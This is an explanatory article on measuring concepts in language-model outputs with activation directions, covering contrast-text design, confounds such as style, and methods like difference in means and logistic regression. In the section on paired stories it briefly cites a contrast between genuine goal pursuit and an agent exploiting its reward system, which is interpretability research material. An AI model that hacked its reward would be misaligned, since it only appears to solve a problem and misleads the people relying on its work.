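# Measuring concepts in model outputs with activation directions, and controlling for confounds

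## What a concept vector measures and how other factors enter it

A concept vector is a direction in the space of a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers build the vector to represent a concept, such as anger or honesty. To measure the concept in a text, they run the text through the model and compare the model's activations with the vector, which gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) applies this method to sentences about environmental, social and governance matters.

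Factors other than the target concept can also change the score. Such a factor is a *confound* if it varies with the concept in the data. For example, if most of the texts that express grief in a collection are also literary, a vector built from them may respond to literary prose. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports that confounds unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced the readings of its emotion vectors.

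### From a text to a score

A language model splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer computes something from a token's current list and adds the result back. The list at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's original numbers and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the *residual stream*. Some of the additions come from attention, which copies information from one token's stream to another's, so the numbers at the last word of a paragraph can reflect the whole paragraph.

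The list of numbers for one token at one layer is an *activation*, and the space of all such lists is *activation space*. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream space, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. This is a good reason to look for meaning in directions and to distrust claims about what an individual coordinate represents.

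Comparing an activation h with a concept vector v takes one of two simple operations. The *dot product*, h · v, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. If v has length 1, the result is the projection of h onto v, that is, how far the activation reaches in that direction. The *cosine* divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (|h| |v|)

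Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the two vectors. Either number can serve as the *concept score*. A text has one activation per token, so researchers must also choose which activations to use, for example the last token's or an average over many tokens.

### Concepts as directions

The procedure rests on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Its best-known early support came in 2013 from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for single words. Subtracting "queen" from "king" gave roughly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man". How often such analogies held depended on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one collection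 but under 30% in a larger one.

The strong form of the hypothesis is that every feature a network uses is a direction. This is false, since models place the days of the week on a circle, for example. The weak form is only that some features are directions, which is hard to refute because any counterexample can be counted among the features that aren't. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one feature and one set of texts. Their most instructive example is a small model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear classifier on the model's activations was only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but the same kind of classifier was 99% accurate at telling "my" pieces from "yours". The model did represent the board, but in terms that the researchers had not thought of first. A concept vector can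 fail for the same reason, so its failure is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the subject.

### Reading, adding, and the state of the model

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes several meanings of "linear". One is measurement, where a linear readout of the activation predicts the concept. Measurement with a simple readout is called *probing*. Another is intervention, where adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts. Adding the vector during generation is called *steering*.

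The direction that measures a concept is not guaranteed to be the one that makes the model express it. Park and colleagues proved that the two can coincide, given a suitable replacement for the ordinary dot product, but the proof covers only the last layer, and researchers usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, compared the vector used to read a concept with the direction that most strongly makes the model write the concept's name. For mathematical concepts, the median cosine between them was 0.02 in a smaller model and 0.01 in a larger one, hardly more than for unrelated directions. For emotions, the average was 0.06 and 0.09, clearly above chance but still small.

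A score also measures something narrower than the model's state. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who feels great after taking a painkiller, and varied only the dose. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector's score was higher for 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000, reflecting how dangerous the situation was, although the user expressed no fear. The researchers concluded that their vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current and upcoming words, and do not persistently track how any one character feels, including the AI assistant. The vectors also do not imply that the model experiences emotion.

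The researchers did look for a standing record, by training a classifier on dialogues with expressed, hidden and unexpressed emotions. It picked the right one of 15 emotions between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little discernible emotional content, so high accuracy on their own dialogues had been a poor guide to what the classifier was detecting.

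### From image classifiers to hundreds of vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced *concept activation vectors* for networks that classify images in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To get a vector for stripes, they collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, recorded the network's activations for both at one layer, and trained a linear classifier to separate them. The vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They could then test whether moving an image's activations slightly in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra".

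They also sorted pictures by their cosine similarity to a concept vector, and the results already showed the problem of confounds. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a vector for "model women", women wearing neckties came first. Each vector captured the labeled concept along with whatever else its example photographs had in common.

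Worse, a concept vector may represent nothing, since even a randomly chosen set of pictures yields a vector, as Kim and colleagues warned. As a safeguard, they retrained the vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures and applied a t-test to the results. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) tried that test on pairings that should show no connection, such as colour for aprons and texture for sharks, and found that every result was significant. A stricter test, which shuffles the examples' labels to measure what chance alone produces, reduced the false positive rate to zero after correction for multiple testing.

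Language models got their version in 2023. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) takes two prompts with opposite properties, such as love and hate, and subtracts the activation of one from that of the other. A single pair carries a good deal of noise, because the two prompts differ in more than the intended property. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages over hundreds of pairs to reduce it. The result is the *difference in means*:

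v = (mean activation on texts with the concept) − (mean activation on comparison texts)

Other methods from that year work on individual attention components or extract the main axis of variation among the pair differences. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reviews them and chooses the difference in means because it is simpler and well supported.

By 2026, researchers were building concept vectors in large sets. Sofroniew and colleagues made 171 for emotions, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses 500 for assorted concepts. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) has the largest of these sets, covering 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts. Nobody can inspect that many vectors by hand, and a flaw in the method used to build them affects the whole set.

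### An example with two axes

Suppose activation space had only two dimensions, with one axis for a concept, such as grief, and a perpendicular axis for ornate style. This is a simple case of a common working assumption that an activation is a weighted sum of many nearly perpendicular directions. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) writes this assumption as a formula. Real activations have style directions too, and *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) describes a way to find them without labels.

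A researcher now takes the grief texts from elegies and the comparison texts from plain news reports. The elegies average 2 for grief and 1.5 for ornateness, and the reports average 0 for both, so the difference in means is (2, 1.5). Its length is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5, and dividing by that gives the unit vector (0.8, 0.6). A text with grief g and ornateness s therefore scores 0.8g + 0.6s.

| Text | Position (g, s) | Dot product | Cosine |
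|---|---|---|---|
| Average elegy | (2, 1.5) | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| Ornate, no grief | (0, 3) | 1.8 | 0.60 |
| Plain, much grief | (2, 0) | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Plain, a trace of grief | (0.5, 0) | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Ornate, much grief | (2, 3) | 3.4 | 0.94 |

The ornate text without grief scores higher than the plain text full of grief. The vector would still separate new elegies from new news reports very well, because ornateness contributes 0.9 of the average elegy's 2.5 points.

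Switching to the cosine puts the two texts in the right order, but the scores are still wrong. The ornate text scores 0.60 when it should score 0, and a plain text with a trace of grief scores the same as one with four times as much, because the cosine doesn't depend on the activation's magnitude.

Concept directions in real models overlap more than those in the drawing. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) treats perpendicular concept directions as an ideal setting, in which changing one concept does not disturb another. Models are thought to depart from this ideal through *superposition*, representing many features in overlapping parts of the space. The 500 vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* have an average cosine with one another of only 0.03, but the standard deviation is 0.28. For random directions in a space of 5,376 dimensions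 it would be about 0.014, so many of these pairs overlap substantially. Some overlap is appropriate, because related concepts should have related vectors, but overlap with style distorts the scores. If the direction for ornateness had a cosine of 0.3 with the true direction for grief, a text with ornateness of strength 3 would score 0.9 on even a perfect grief vector from its ornateness alone.

Park and colleagues show that one can change the angles between concept directions without changing any predicted probability, by stretching and skewing the space in which a model represents its output words and compensating on the input side. A cosine of zero is therefore weaker evidence that two concepts are independent than it appears.

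### Three places where error enters

The problem in the grief example came from the texts used to compute the vector. If the comparison texts had been as ornate as the elegies, averaging (0, 1.5), the difference would have been (2, 0) and the unit vector (1, 0). The ornate text would then score 0 and the plain one 2. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists properties other than the concept that tend to differ between real contrast sets: length, syntax, shared words, answer format and the framing of the task. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) calls a vector *entangled* with a second concept if activations that contain the second concept always score higher on the vector than activations that don't. In its study of skin-cancer images, the choice of comparison pictures substantially changed what a vector meant.

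When two factors always occur together in the examples, no formula can separate them using those examples alone. Park and colleagues note that if the French texts are disproportionately about men, a trained probe's direction for French could also encode gender. The solution is to write or choose contrast texts that differ only in the concept before computing the direction.

Good example texts can still yield a poor concept vector, because the same texts give different directions depending on the layer, tokens and formula used in the calculation. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) finds that hundreds of concepts that had seemed impossible to steer became steerable after a slight change in the tokens and layers used to extract their vectors. For measurement, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* finds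 that a simple linear probe was more accurate than concept vectors from a more elaborate algorithm in all twelve comparisons on the same sentences.

All these choices are made while computing the direction. If the resulting direction still includes something unwanted, the researcher can correct it by removing the variation that all the texts share, or by removing a specific factor such as style. In the example, subtracting the style component from (0.8, 0.6) leaves (0.8, 0), which points along grief alone. To find the style axis, the researcher needs other texts in which style varies and grief does not.

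The last factor is the texts being scored. Suppose the flawed vector (0.8, 0.6) is used to score two equally ornate texts, one without grief at (0, 3) and one with it at (2, 3). They score 1.8 and 3.4. The gap of 1.6 is due entirely to grief, because style adds the same 1.8 to both scores. So the vector is usable here, even though it ranked an ornate text above one that expressed grief. It would probably work for comparing two answers to the same prompt in the same register, but it would mislead anyone who used it to compare poems with reports. Matching the outputs before comparing them deals with this error, and tests on new kinds of text show how large it is. Scaling the scores against a reference set addresses a different problem, which is that 1.8 on a grief vector and 1.8 on an anger vector need not mean equal amounts of the two concepts.

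## Writing examples that differ only in the concept

In a difference in means, the comparison texts determine the direction as much as the concept texts do. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, illustrate this with the sentence "This film is wonderful". Subtracting the activations for "This film is awful" leaves the difference between liking and disliking. Subtracting those for "This film lasts two hours" leaves a mixture of liking the film and expressing an opinion of any kind, and angry reviews also express an opinion.

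In tests on sentiment, politics and depression in five models, the researchers built one vector by contrasting a concept with its opposite and another by contrasting it with neutral texts. They scaled the two vectors to equal length and added each to the model's activations. The score of a classifier that separates the two poles moved by 0.29 standardized units on average with the first vector and by 0.055 with the second. This shows that the two vectors for the same concept point in quite different directions. It doesn't make opposites the better comparison for every purpose, because the classifier was also trained on opposites.

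### Opposites, neutral texts and averages

Suppose activation space had three axes: how pleasant a text's emotion is, how aroused it is, and whether the text conveys any emotion. A calm story would sit at (1, −1, 1), and the vector for calm would depend on what the researcher subtracts from that point.

| Comparison texts | Their average | Calm minus the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious stories | (−1, 1, 1) | (2, −2, 0) |
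| Excited stories | (1, 1, 1) | (0, −2, 0) |
| Neutral texts | (0, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1) |
| Many emotions, evenly balanced | (0, 0, 1) | (1, −1, 0) |
| Many emotions, mostly unpleasant | (−0.5, 0, 1) | (1.5, −1, 0) |

Anxious and excited are both reasonable opposites of calm, yet the calm-anxious and calm-excited vectors have a cosine of only 0.71. The first measures pleasantness and low arousal together, while the second measures only low arousal. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore treat each vector as representing a pair of concepts rather than a single one. Their collection includes one pair that contrasts truthfulness with lying and another that contrasts intellectual honesty about limits with overclaiming. Both could be called "honesty", but someone who makes an inflated claim they sincerely believe is overclaiming without lying.

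Contrasting a concept with its opposite cancels whatever the two share, such as the presence of emotion. But the score then runs from one to the other, so a tax form and a story that is half calm and half anxious would both score zero on the first vector. Some concepts, such as grief, also have no obvious opposite.

Neutral comparison texts avoid the need for an opposite, but the resulting vector also includes everything that distinguishes emotional writing from neutral writing. In the example, an excited story scores 0.58 on the unit vector for calm against neutral, compared with 0 for the neutral text.

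Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, found an extreme case of this. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each vector was the difference in activations between an instruction to apply that theory to a dilemma and a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons. In three models, the part that distinguished the two vectors made up only 5–8% of their squared length, a cosine of about 0.84 to 0.90. The shared part resembled the effect of asking for an unnamed ethical framework, so a high score on the "utilitarian" vector would mostly indicate ethical theorizing of any kind. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built the same way, shared much less, so the size of the problem depends on the concept.

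The last option is to subtract the average of a whole collection. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes this as a common fallback when matched comparison texts are unavailable. The average includes the concept texts themselves, but this turns out to be harmless. If they make up a share p of the collection, then

(concept mean) − (overall mean) = (1 − p) × [(concept mean) − (mean of the rest)]

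The result points in the same direction as a comparison with everything else in the collection, but is shorter. That direction depends on what else the collection contains, as the last two rows of the table show. Scherbakov and colleagues object that a vector for calm, measured against a set of mostly negative emotions, largely follows the general axis from unpleasant to pleasant, and that its meaning shifts whenever the set changes.

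The second half of this objection is stronger. Calm is a pleasant emotion, so even a perfectly balanced set of examples leaves pleasantness in the vector. Contrasting calm with anxious, the remedy offered with the objection, has the same problem. Only a comparison with an equally pleasant emotion, such as excitement, removes it. The best comparison is usually the most similar of the things the score must distinguish from the concept.

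To measure how much sentiment a text has, whether positive or negative, a researcher can average the activations for both poles and subtract those for neutral texts. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) does this and calls the result "bipolar", but Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues use that word for one pole minus the other, so the formula is a more reliable guide than the name to what is being measured.

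### Two stories from one setup

Scherbakov and colleagues call their collection of texts *Feature Stories*. For each of the 1,036 pairs, the only human input is a sentence or two of guidance, which the researchers drafted with the help of language models. The guidance for genuine goal pursuit versus reward hacking describes one agent who works toward the intended objective and another who exploits the reward system. It defines the contrast as "whether one actually solves the problem or just appears to".

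A language model receives the pair, the guidance, a language and a genre. It invents a setup with a protagonist, a situation and some shared constraints, and writes two stories from it, one for each side of the pair. The prompt specifies a length of 200–400 words per story. The model does this ten times, with a new setup each time, for each combination of five languages and ten genres, which range from diaries and fables to memos and news reports. A second model repeats the process. This gives 5 × 10 × 10 × 2 = 1,000 stories for each side of each pair and 2,072,000 in total, for about $500.

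Pairing ensures that both sides contain the same mixture of characters, settings and genres, so that these cancel. If a quality check rejects one story, its partner should therefore go too. Pairing doesn't change the arithmetic, because with equally weighted pairs, the average of the differences within pairs equals the difference between the two averages.

The stories cover a range of genres to help the vector generalize across them. If every story were a diary, the first-person voice would still cancel, because it appears on both sides of the comparison. But the vector would then represent reward hacking as it appears in diaries, and might respond poorly to it in a memo.

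The researchers write that the design holds everything except the concept constant "by construction". But the matching relies on a prompt, so it is only as good as the generator's compliance, and the plots have to differ somewhere for the concept to appear. A story about cheating on a test will mention loopholes and scores that the matching honest story doesn't need. The names of the concepts are less of a concern, because for the median pair no story contained the name of its own side.

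### Stories that never name the emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic derived their emotion vectors from stories that were not written in pairs. Anthropic published the prompt but not the stories, and Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used it to regenerate them with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The design combines each of 171 emotions with each of 100 topics and uses 12 stories per combination, for a total of 205,200. The topics are everyday situations, such as a neighbor wanting to install a fence or a traveler missing an important event because of a delayed flight. Each emotion's vector is the average activation for its stories minus the average for all 171 emotions.

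Since every emotion has the same 100 topics, any effect a topic has regardless of emotion is the same in every average, and the subtraction removes it. The subtraction does not remove effects that depend on the combination of topic and emotion. To write a grief-stricken story about a fence, the generator may have to introduce a death, while a smug one may need a defeated rival. Such events then become part of the vector. Scherbakov and colleagues similarly argue that when a model writes the stories for each emotion independently, the vector can include differences in topic, style and plot. Their shared setups give tighter control, but the emotion design doesn't need opposites.

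The prompt also forbids the emotion's name and its direct synonyms. The story must convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. Otherwise, a vector built from sentences like "I am furious" may detect the word rather than the anger. Hollowell read 300 of the new stories, ten for each of 30 emotions. The intended emotion was clear in 298, and none used its name or an obvious variant. Hollowell was the only reader, and the reported check covers the name but not every synonym.

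A story that avoids the word "sad" can still convey sadness through other words, such as "sobbing" or "empty chairs". Hollowell rebuilt the vectors from the model's word embeddings, the numbers that each token starts with before the first layer. Averages of these contain no information about word order or context, yet the main axis along which the 171 vectors differed had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings of pleasantness, compared with 0.72 two-thirds of the way through the model. For arousal, the correlation on the second axis was 0.18 with embeddings and 0.67 in the later layer. Banning emotion names therefore removes the most obvious cue, but word choice may still account for much of the success of a vector for a pleasant or unpleasant emotion.

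Smaller versions of the design keep the ban but subtract a different average. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony, uses 23 emotions, 25 topics and five stories for each pair of emotion and topic. It subtracts the average over those 23 emotions, so its vector for an emotion would differ from one computed with the average over all 171, even if both used the same stories for that emotion.

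### Controls for vivid writing

Emotional passages tend to be more vivid than neutral ones, so a vector meant to measure emotion may respond to vividness instead. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides 480 short English texts to help separate the two. A clinical psychologist wrote 192 vignettes for eight emotions, such as rage, grief and admiration, without using emotion words. Each has a neutral version with the same characters, objects and setting and about the same length.

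In one rage vignette, a father finds that his daughter's college fund is empty and that his brother signed six withdrawals over nine months. In the twin, the brother co-signed the original account, six automatic deposits have arrived over nine months, and the balance has grown by four percent. The texts are 82 and 81 words long.

Another 48 texts match the emotional vignettes in length, sentence complexity and density of description, but have no human stakes. They describe things like a lathe machining brass or a ship navigating coastal waters. Keeman concludes that a probe is detecting rich description if it also gives these texts high scores, and emotion if it responds only to the emotional vignettes.

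That second conclusion needs the neutral twins too, because the lathe texts lack people as well as emotion. The two controls together allow the following readings:

| Emotional vignettes | Neutral twins | Vivid texts without stakes | What the probe probably detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | Emotion, or the high stakes that come with it |
| High | Low | High | Rich description |
| High | High | Low | People, families, money and similar subject matter |
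| High | High | High | Narrative prose in general |
| Low | Low | Low | Emotion words, if texts that contain them score high |

Even in the first row, the rage vignette differs from the one it is paired with by a betrayal and a financial loss, so a probe for bad news would separate the two just as well. Showing that a vector measures rage in particular also requires checking that it scores rage vignettes higher than vignettes about grief or terror.

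Keeman checked the word ban with standard text-analysis tools. Scores from a general sentiment dictionary differed between the vignettes and their twins, but none of the strongly positive or negative words it matched named an emotion. Typical matches were "hand", "block" and "clean". A small neural classifier rated the vignettes as more emotional than the twins, with average probabilities of 0.44 and 0.24, but it identified the correct emotion only 5.2% of the time. Guessing would be right 14.3% of the time, and the classifier's accuracy was 82.5% on texts that used emotion words.

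The ban may have removed some of the evidence of which emotion was present, but the classifier's weakness probably explains more of the result. In Keeman's earlier study of 96 such vignettes, probes on the activations of six language models were only 1–7% worse at telling the eight emotions apart than on texts with emotion words.

Some confounds remain. According to Keeman, the loathing texts may contain dehumanizing phrases, such as calling a child a "scheduling problem", that models associate with disgust. Stories of admiration and amazement may be more interesting than the texts they are paired with. One author wrote everything, so the whole set reflects that author's writing habits.

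### Changing the storyteller

When a language model writes the examples, the vector also reflects that model's habits. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested how much this matters with two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions and then read both collections. The researchers built a set of emotion vectors for every combination of writer and reader, and compared the first two axes of variation among the vectors with human ratings of pleasantness (valence) and arousal.

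| Model reading | Stories by | Highest correlation with valence | Highest correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The valence result held in every combination of model and story source. The arousal result more than doubled in Apertus and nearly doubled in Gemma when Gemma wrote the stories. Apertus did better with Gemma's stories than with its own, so the improvement can't be due to a model understanding its own writing best. The researchers suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in physical signs of arousal, but they did not analyze the texts to check.

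Each figure is the best from any layer, so the figures overstate how well all four combinations do, and nine stories per emotion is very few. Hollowell's 0.67 for arousal with Claude's stories is even higher, but it comes from a different reading model and 1,200 stories per emotion, so it may not be higher because Claude wrote the stories.

Larger studies also find that the source of the stories matters. Scherbakov and colleagues compared vectors built from one generator's stories with vectors built for the same pairs from another generator's stories, and the median cosine was about 0.87. Vectors from similarly sized samples of the mixed collection agreed almost perfectly, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Each generator's vectors still separated the other's stories almost without error, so an accuracy test would have missed the change in direction.

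Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, built vectors for six emotions from three sets of stories and four sets of images. They compared how the emotions related to one another, and the median similarity was 0.99 between models given the same source and 0.90 between sources given to the same model, where 1 means identical relations. The sources included both stories and photographs of faces, which differ much more than stories by different writers do. As in the study by van der Ben and colleagues, agreement with human ratings was more consistent for valence than for arousal.

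A vector may be weak because of the examples used to build it. If every story in a collection is equally intense, no formula can recover a direction for intensity from it. An easy way to test whether the direction depends on the generator is to use two generators and build a separate vector from each one's examples.

### What to match, vary and ban

| Treatment | Features of the examples |
|---|---|
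| Match within each pair | Topic, characters, setting, length, genre, narrative person, sentence complexity, amount of description |
| Vary from pair to pair | Topics, genres, generators, ways of showing the concept, and languages if the outputs will vary in language |
| Ban from both sides | Names of the concept and its opposite, their synonyms and inflected forms, stock phrases such as "lost his temper" |

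The ban on naming the concept has to apply to both sets of stories. If calm stories can't use the word "calm" but anxious stories can use "anxious", the vector can reflect the absence of the word "anxious" instead of calm itself.

Software can enforce some of this. *AutoLexSteer*, which builds its contrasts from short lists of clue words, rejects clues that contain the target word or a form of it, vague fillers such as "thing" and "situation", and pairs of lists whose lengths differ by more than two tokens. These rules removed about 18% of its raw material. A two-token limit would be needlessly strict for 300-word stories, where a few percent makes more sense. *AutoLexSteer* uses a language model to judge whether two lists are stylistically balanced. A researcher should still read a sample of the texts, because a story can pass every word filter and fail to convey the concept. One of the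 two failures in Hollowell's sample was meant to show perplexity but showed guilt.

When a style is part of the concept, matching examples on that style also removes part of the concept. *Feature Stories* includes a contrast between verbosity and terseness, for example, and two stories of equal length and density would hardly differ in it. Panic is a less obvious case, because writers often convey it in short, broken sentences. Giving panicked and calm stories the same rhythm removes a possible confound, but it also removes part of what conveys the panic and may make the examples unnatural.

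Which vector is better depends on the texts being scored. If some of the outputs are terse for unrelated reasons, such as an instruction to be brief, the researcher should match sentence length across the examples and accept a vector that misses some panic. If all the outputs are fiction in a similar style, keeping the natural rhythm of panicked writing in the examples does less harm. If it isn't clear which case applies, the researcher can build both vectors and check whether they rank the outputs differently.

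## Computing the direction from activations

After writing the examples, the researcher runs each text through the model and records one activation for it. This gives two sets of points in activation space, one for the texts with the concept and one for the comparison texts. The difference between their means is one way to get a direction. Other methods solve different mathematical problems, so two methods can give different directions even when the examples are perfectly matched.

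### Four formulas

Let a be the activation of a text, and let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average activations of the texts with the concept and of the comparison texts. In these symbols, the difference in means is

v = μ₊ − μ₋

The difference in means also solves a prediction problem. Suppose we predict a text's activation as b + t·h, where the label t is 1 if the text has the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The h that minimizes the total squared error is μ₊ − μ₋. The difference in means therefore describes how activations change, on average, when the concept is present.

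*Logistic regression* predicts in the opposite direction, from the activation to the label. It estimates the probability that a text has the concept as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b))

and chooses the weights w and the constant b to maximize the total log probability of the correct labels, usually minus a penalty for large weights. The weights w then serve as the concept vector.

The *covariance-corrected difference* also aims to tell the two classes apart:

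w = C⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here C is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies among texts of the same class and which coordinates vary together. This direction maximizes the gap between the class means relative to the spread within the classes. The method is more commonly called linear discriminant analysis, the name Braun (2025) uses in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. If the activations in a class vary equally in all directions, the correction changes only the length of the vector.

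The fourth method needs paired texts. It takes the difference d = a₊ − a₋ for each pair and finds the *first principal component*, the unit vector u that maximizes

average of (u · d)² = (u · m)² + variance of (u · d)

where m is the average difference. The first term favors the difference in means. The second favors whatever varies most from one pair to the next, which could be topic or length. Standard software subtracts the average from the data before it computes principal components, and this deletes the first term. To avoid that, the researcher can turn off the subtraction or reverse the sign of a random half of the differences. The component also has no inherent sign, so someone has to check which end stands for the concept.

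### A weight on an axis where the classes don't differ

Suppose a researcher has matched grief texts and comparison texts for ornateness, so that the class means differ by (2, 0). Within each class, however, the more ornate texts still tend to sit higher on the grief axis. Both coordinates have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8:

C = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

C⁻¹ = [[2.78, −2.22], [−2.22, 2.78]]

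C⁻¹(2, 0) = (5.56, −4.44)

The covariance-corrected direction, scaled to length 1, is about (0.78, −0.62). It has a large negative weight on ornateness, even though the two classes are equally ornate on average.

Ornateness gets a weight because it helps predict variation in the first coordinate that is unrelated to the label. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first removes the part that ornateness predicts. The standard deviation within each class falls from 1 to 0.6 while the means stay 2 apart, so the gap between the classes grows from 2 standard deviations to 3.3. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, the *AUROC* rises from 0.92 to 0.99. The AUROC is the chance that a random text with the concept scores above a random text without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

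The table shows the gap, in standard deviations, for each method, first on texts like the examples and then on new texts where ornateness varies independently of the grief axis.

| Method | Direction | Gap on similar texts | Gap on the new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Covariance-corrected difference | (0.78, −0.62) | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Logistic regression, many texts and no penalty | (0.78, −0.62) | 3.3 | 1.6 |
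| First principal component, random pairs | (0.94, 0.33) | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| The same after subtracting the average difference | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The classifiers perform much better than the difference in means on familiar texts but worse on the new ones. Their weights also misdescribe the concept, because (0.78, −0.62) would imply that grief texts are plain, which is false. An average grief text at (2, 0) scores 1.56 on this vector, while an equally sad but very ornate one at (2, 3) scores −0.31, below the average comparison text. Such a text would be very rare among the examples, but a model could easily produce one if a user asked for ornate prose.

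A classifier treats all variation within a class as noise, which is a problem when the score should measure how much grief a text expresses. If the grief texts that express more grief are also more ornate, the correction subtracts part of what the researcher wants to measure.

The principal component is off in the other direction, toward ornateness, mostly because the texts were paired at random. If both texts in each pair were equally ornate, ornateness would cancel in every difference, and the component would move toward (1, 0).

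### Pattern-based concept vectors

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proved that logistic regression and another common classifier, the support vector machine, tend to tilt away from the concept direction when the noise is correlated in this way. Their remedy is the *pattern-based concept vector*, which predicts the activations from the labels:

h = (covariance of a and t) / (variance of t)

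With two classes, the formula reduces to the difference in means, so a difference in means is already a pattern-based vector. The formula would also work with graded labels, such as ratings of grief from 0 to 10, but the paper leaves that for future work.

The two kinds of vector also respond differently to the scale of the activations. If one coordinate becomes 1,000 times larger, the pattern's entry for it grows by the same factor, but its weight in an unpenalized logistic regression shrinks by that factor, which keeps the classifier's predictions the same. The size of a classifier's weight therefore doesn't reliably show how much the concept changes that coordinate.

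Pahde and colleagues tested the idea on image models, where they could edit a concept into a picture and observe the change in activation. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and swapped the body parts of computer-generated birds. In VGG16, an older image classifier, the pattern-based vectors were closer to the observed change than the support vector machine's weights at all 13 convolutional layers and for all three image sets. The support vector machine was better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it. The comparison favors the difference in means because the observed change is itself a difference between activations, but that change is also what most people mean by a concept's direction.

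The choice also mattered when they used the vectors to train a model not to rely on the timestamps. With a timestamp on every test picture, VGG16 was 28% accurate before the correction, 30–37% with vectors from four kinds of classifier, and 69% with the pattern-based vector. In a vision transformer, whose design is closer to a language model's, accuracy was 72% with the best classifier vector and 73% with the pattern-based one. The pattern-based vector's advantage may therefore be much smaller in some models.

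The classifier is still better for deciding whether a text contains the concept, as Pahde and colleagues acknowledge. It works best when there are enough labeled texts to estimate the correlations it uses, and when the new texts come from the same source as the examples, so that those correlations still hold. One such use is flagging outputs from one model under one fixed prompt. The difference in means is safer for comparing how much grief two models express in different styles, because the correlations may change with the style.

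### Disagreement in thousands of dimensions

The methods can differ much more in real activation spaces than in the two-dimensional example. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B two conflicting instructions, one in the developer's system message and one from the user, and predicted from its activations which one it would follow. Accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes, peaked at 0.81 for the difference in means, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the covariance-corrected difference.

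The difference in means had an average absolute cosine of 0.02 with the covariance-corrected direction and 0.07 with the logistic regression weights. The average between the latter two was 0.30. Random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional space would average about 0.01.

The difference in means was not necessarily the correct direction here. Without looking at any activations, the researchers could predict the outcome with 0.80 accuracy from the type of conflict and the wording of the instructions. The difference in means was barely more accurate, so it may largely reflect which instructions the model tends to obey. A difference in means excludes only factors that have the same average in both classes. In the elegy example, average ornateness differed between the classes, so collecting more elegies would not have removed it from the direction.

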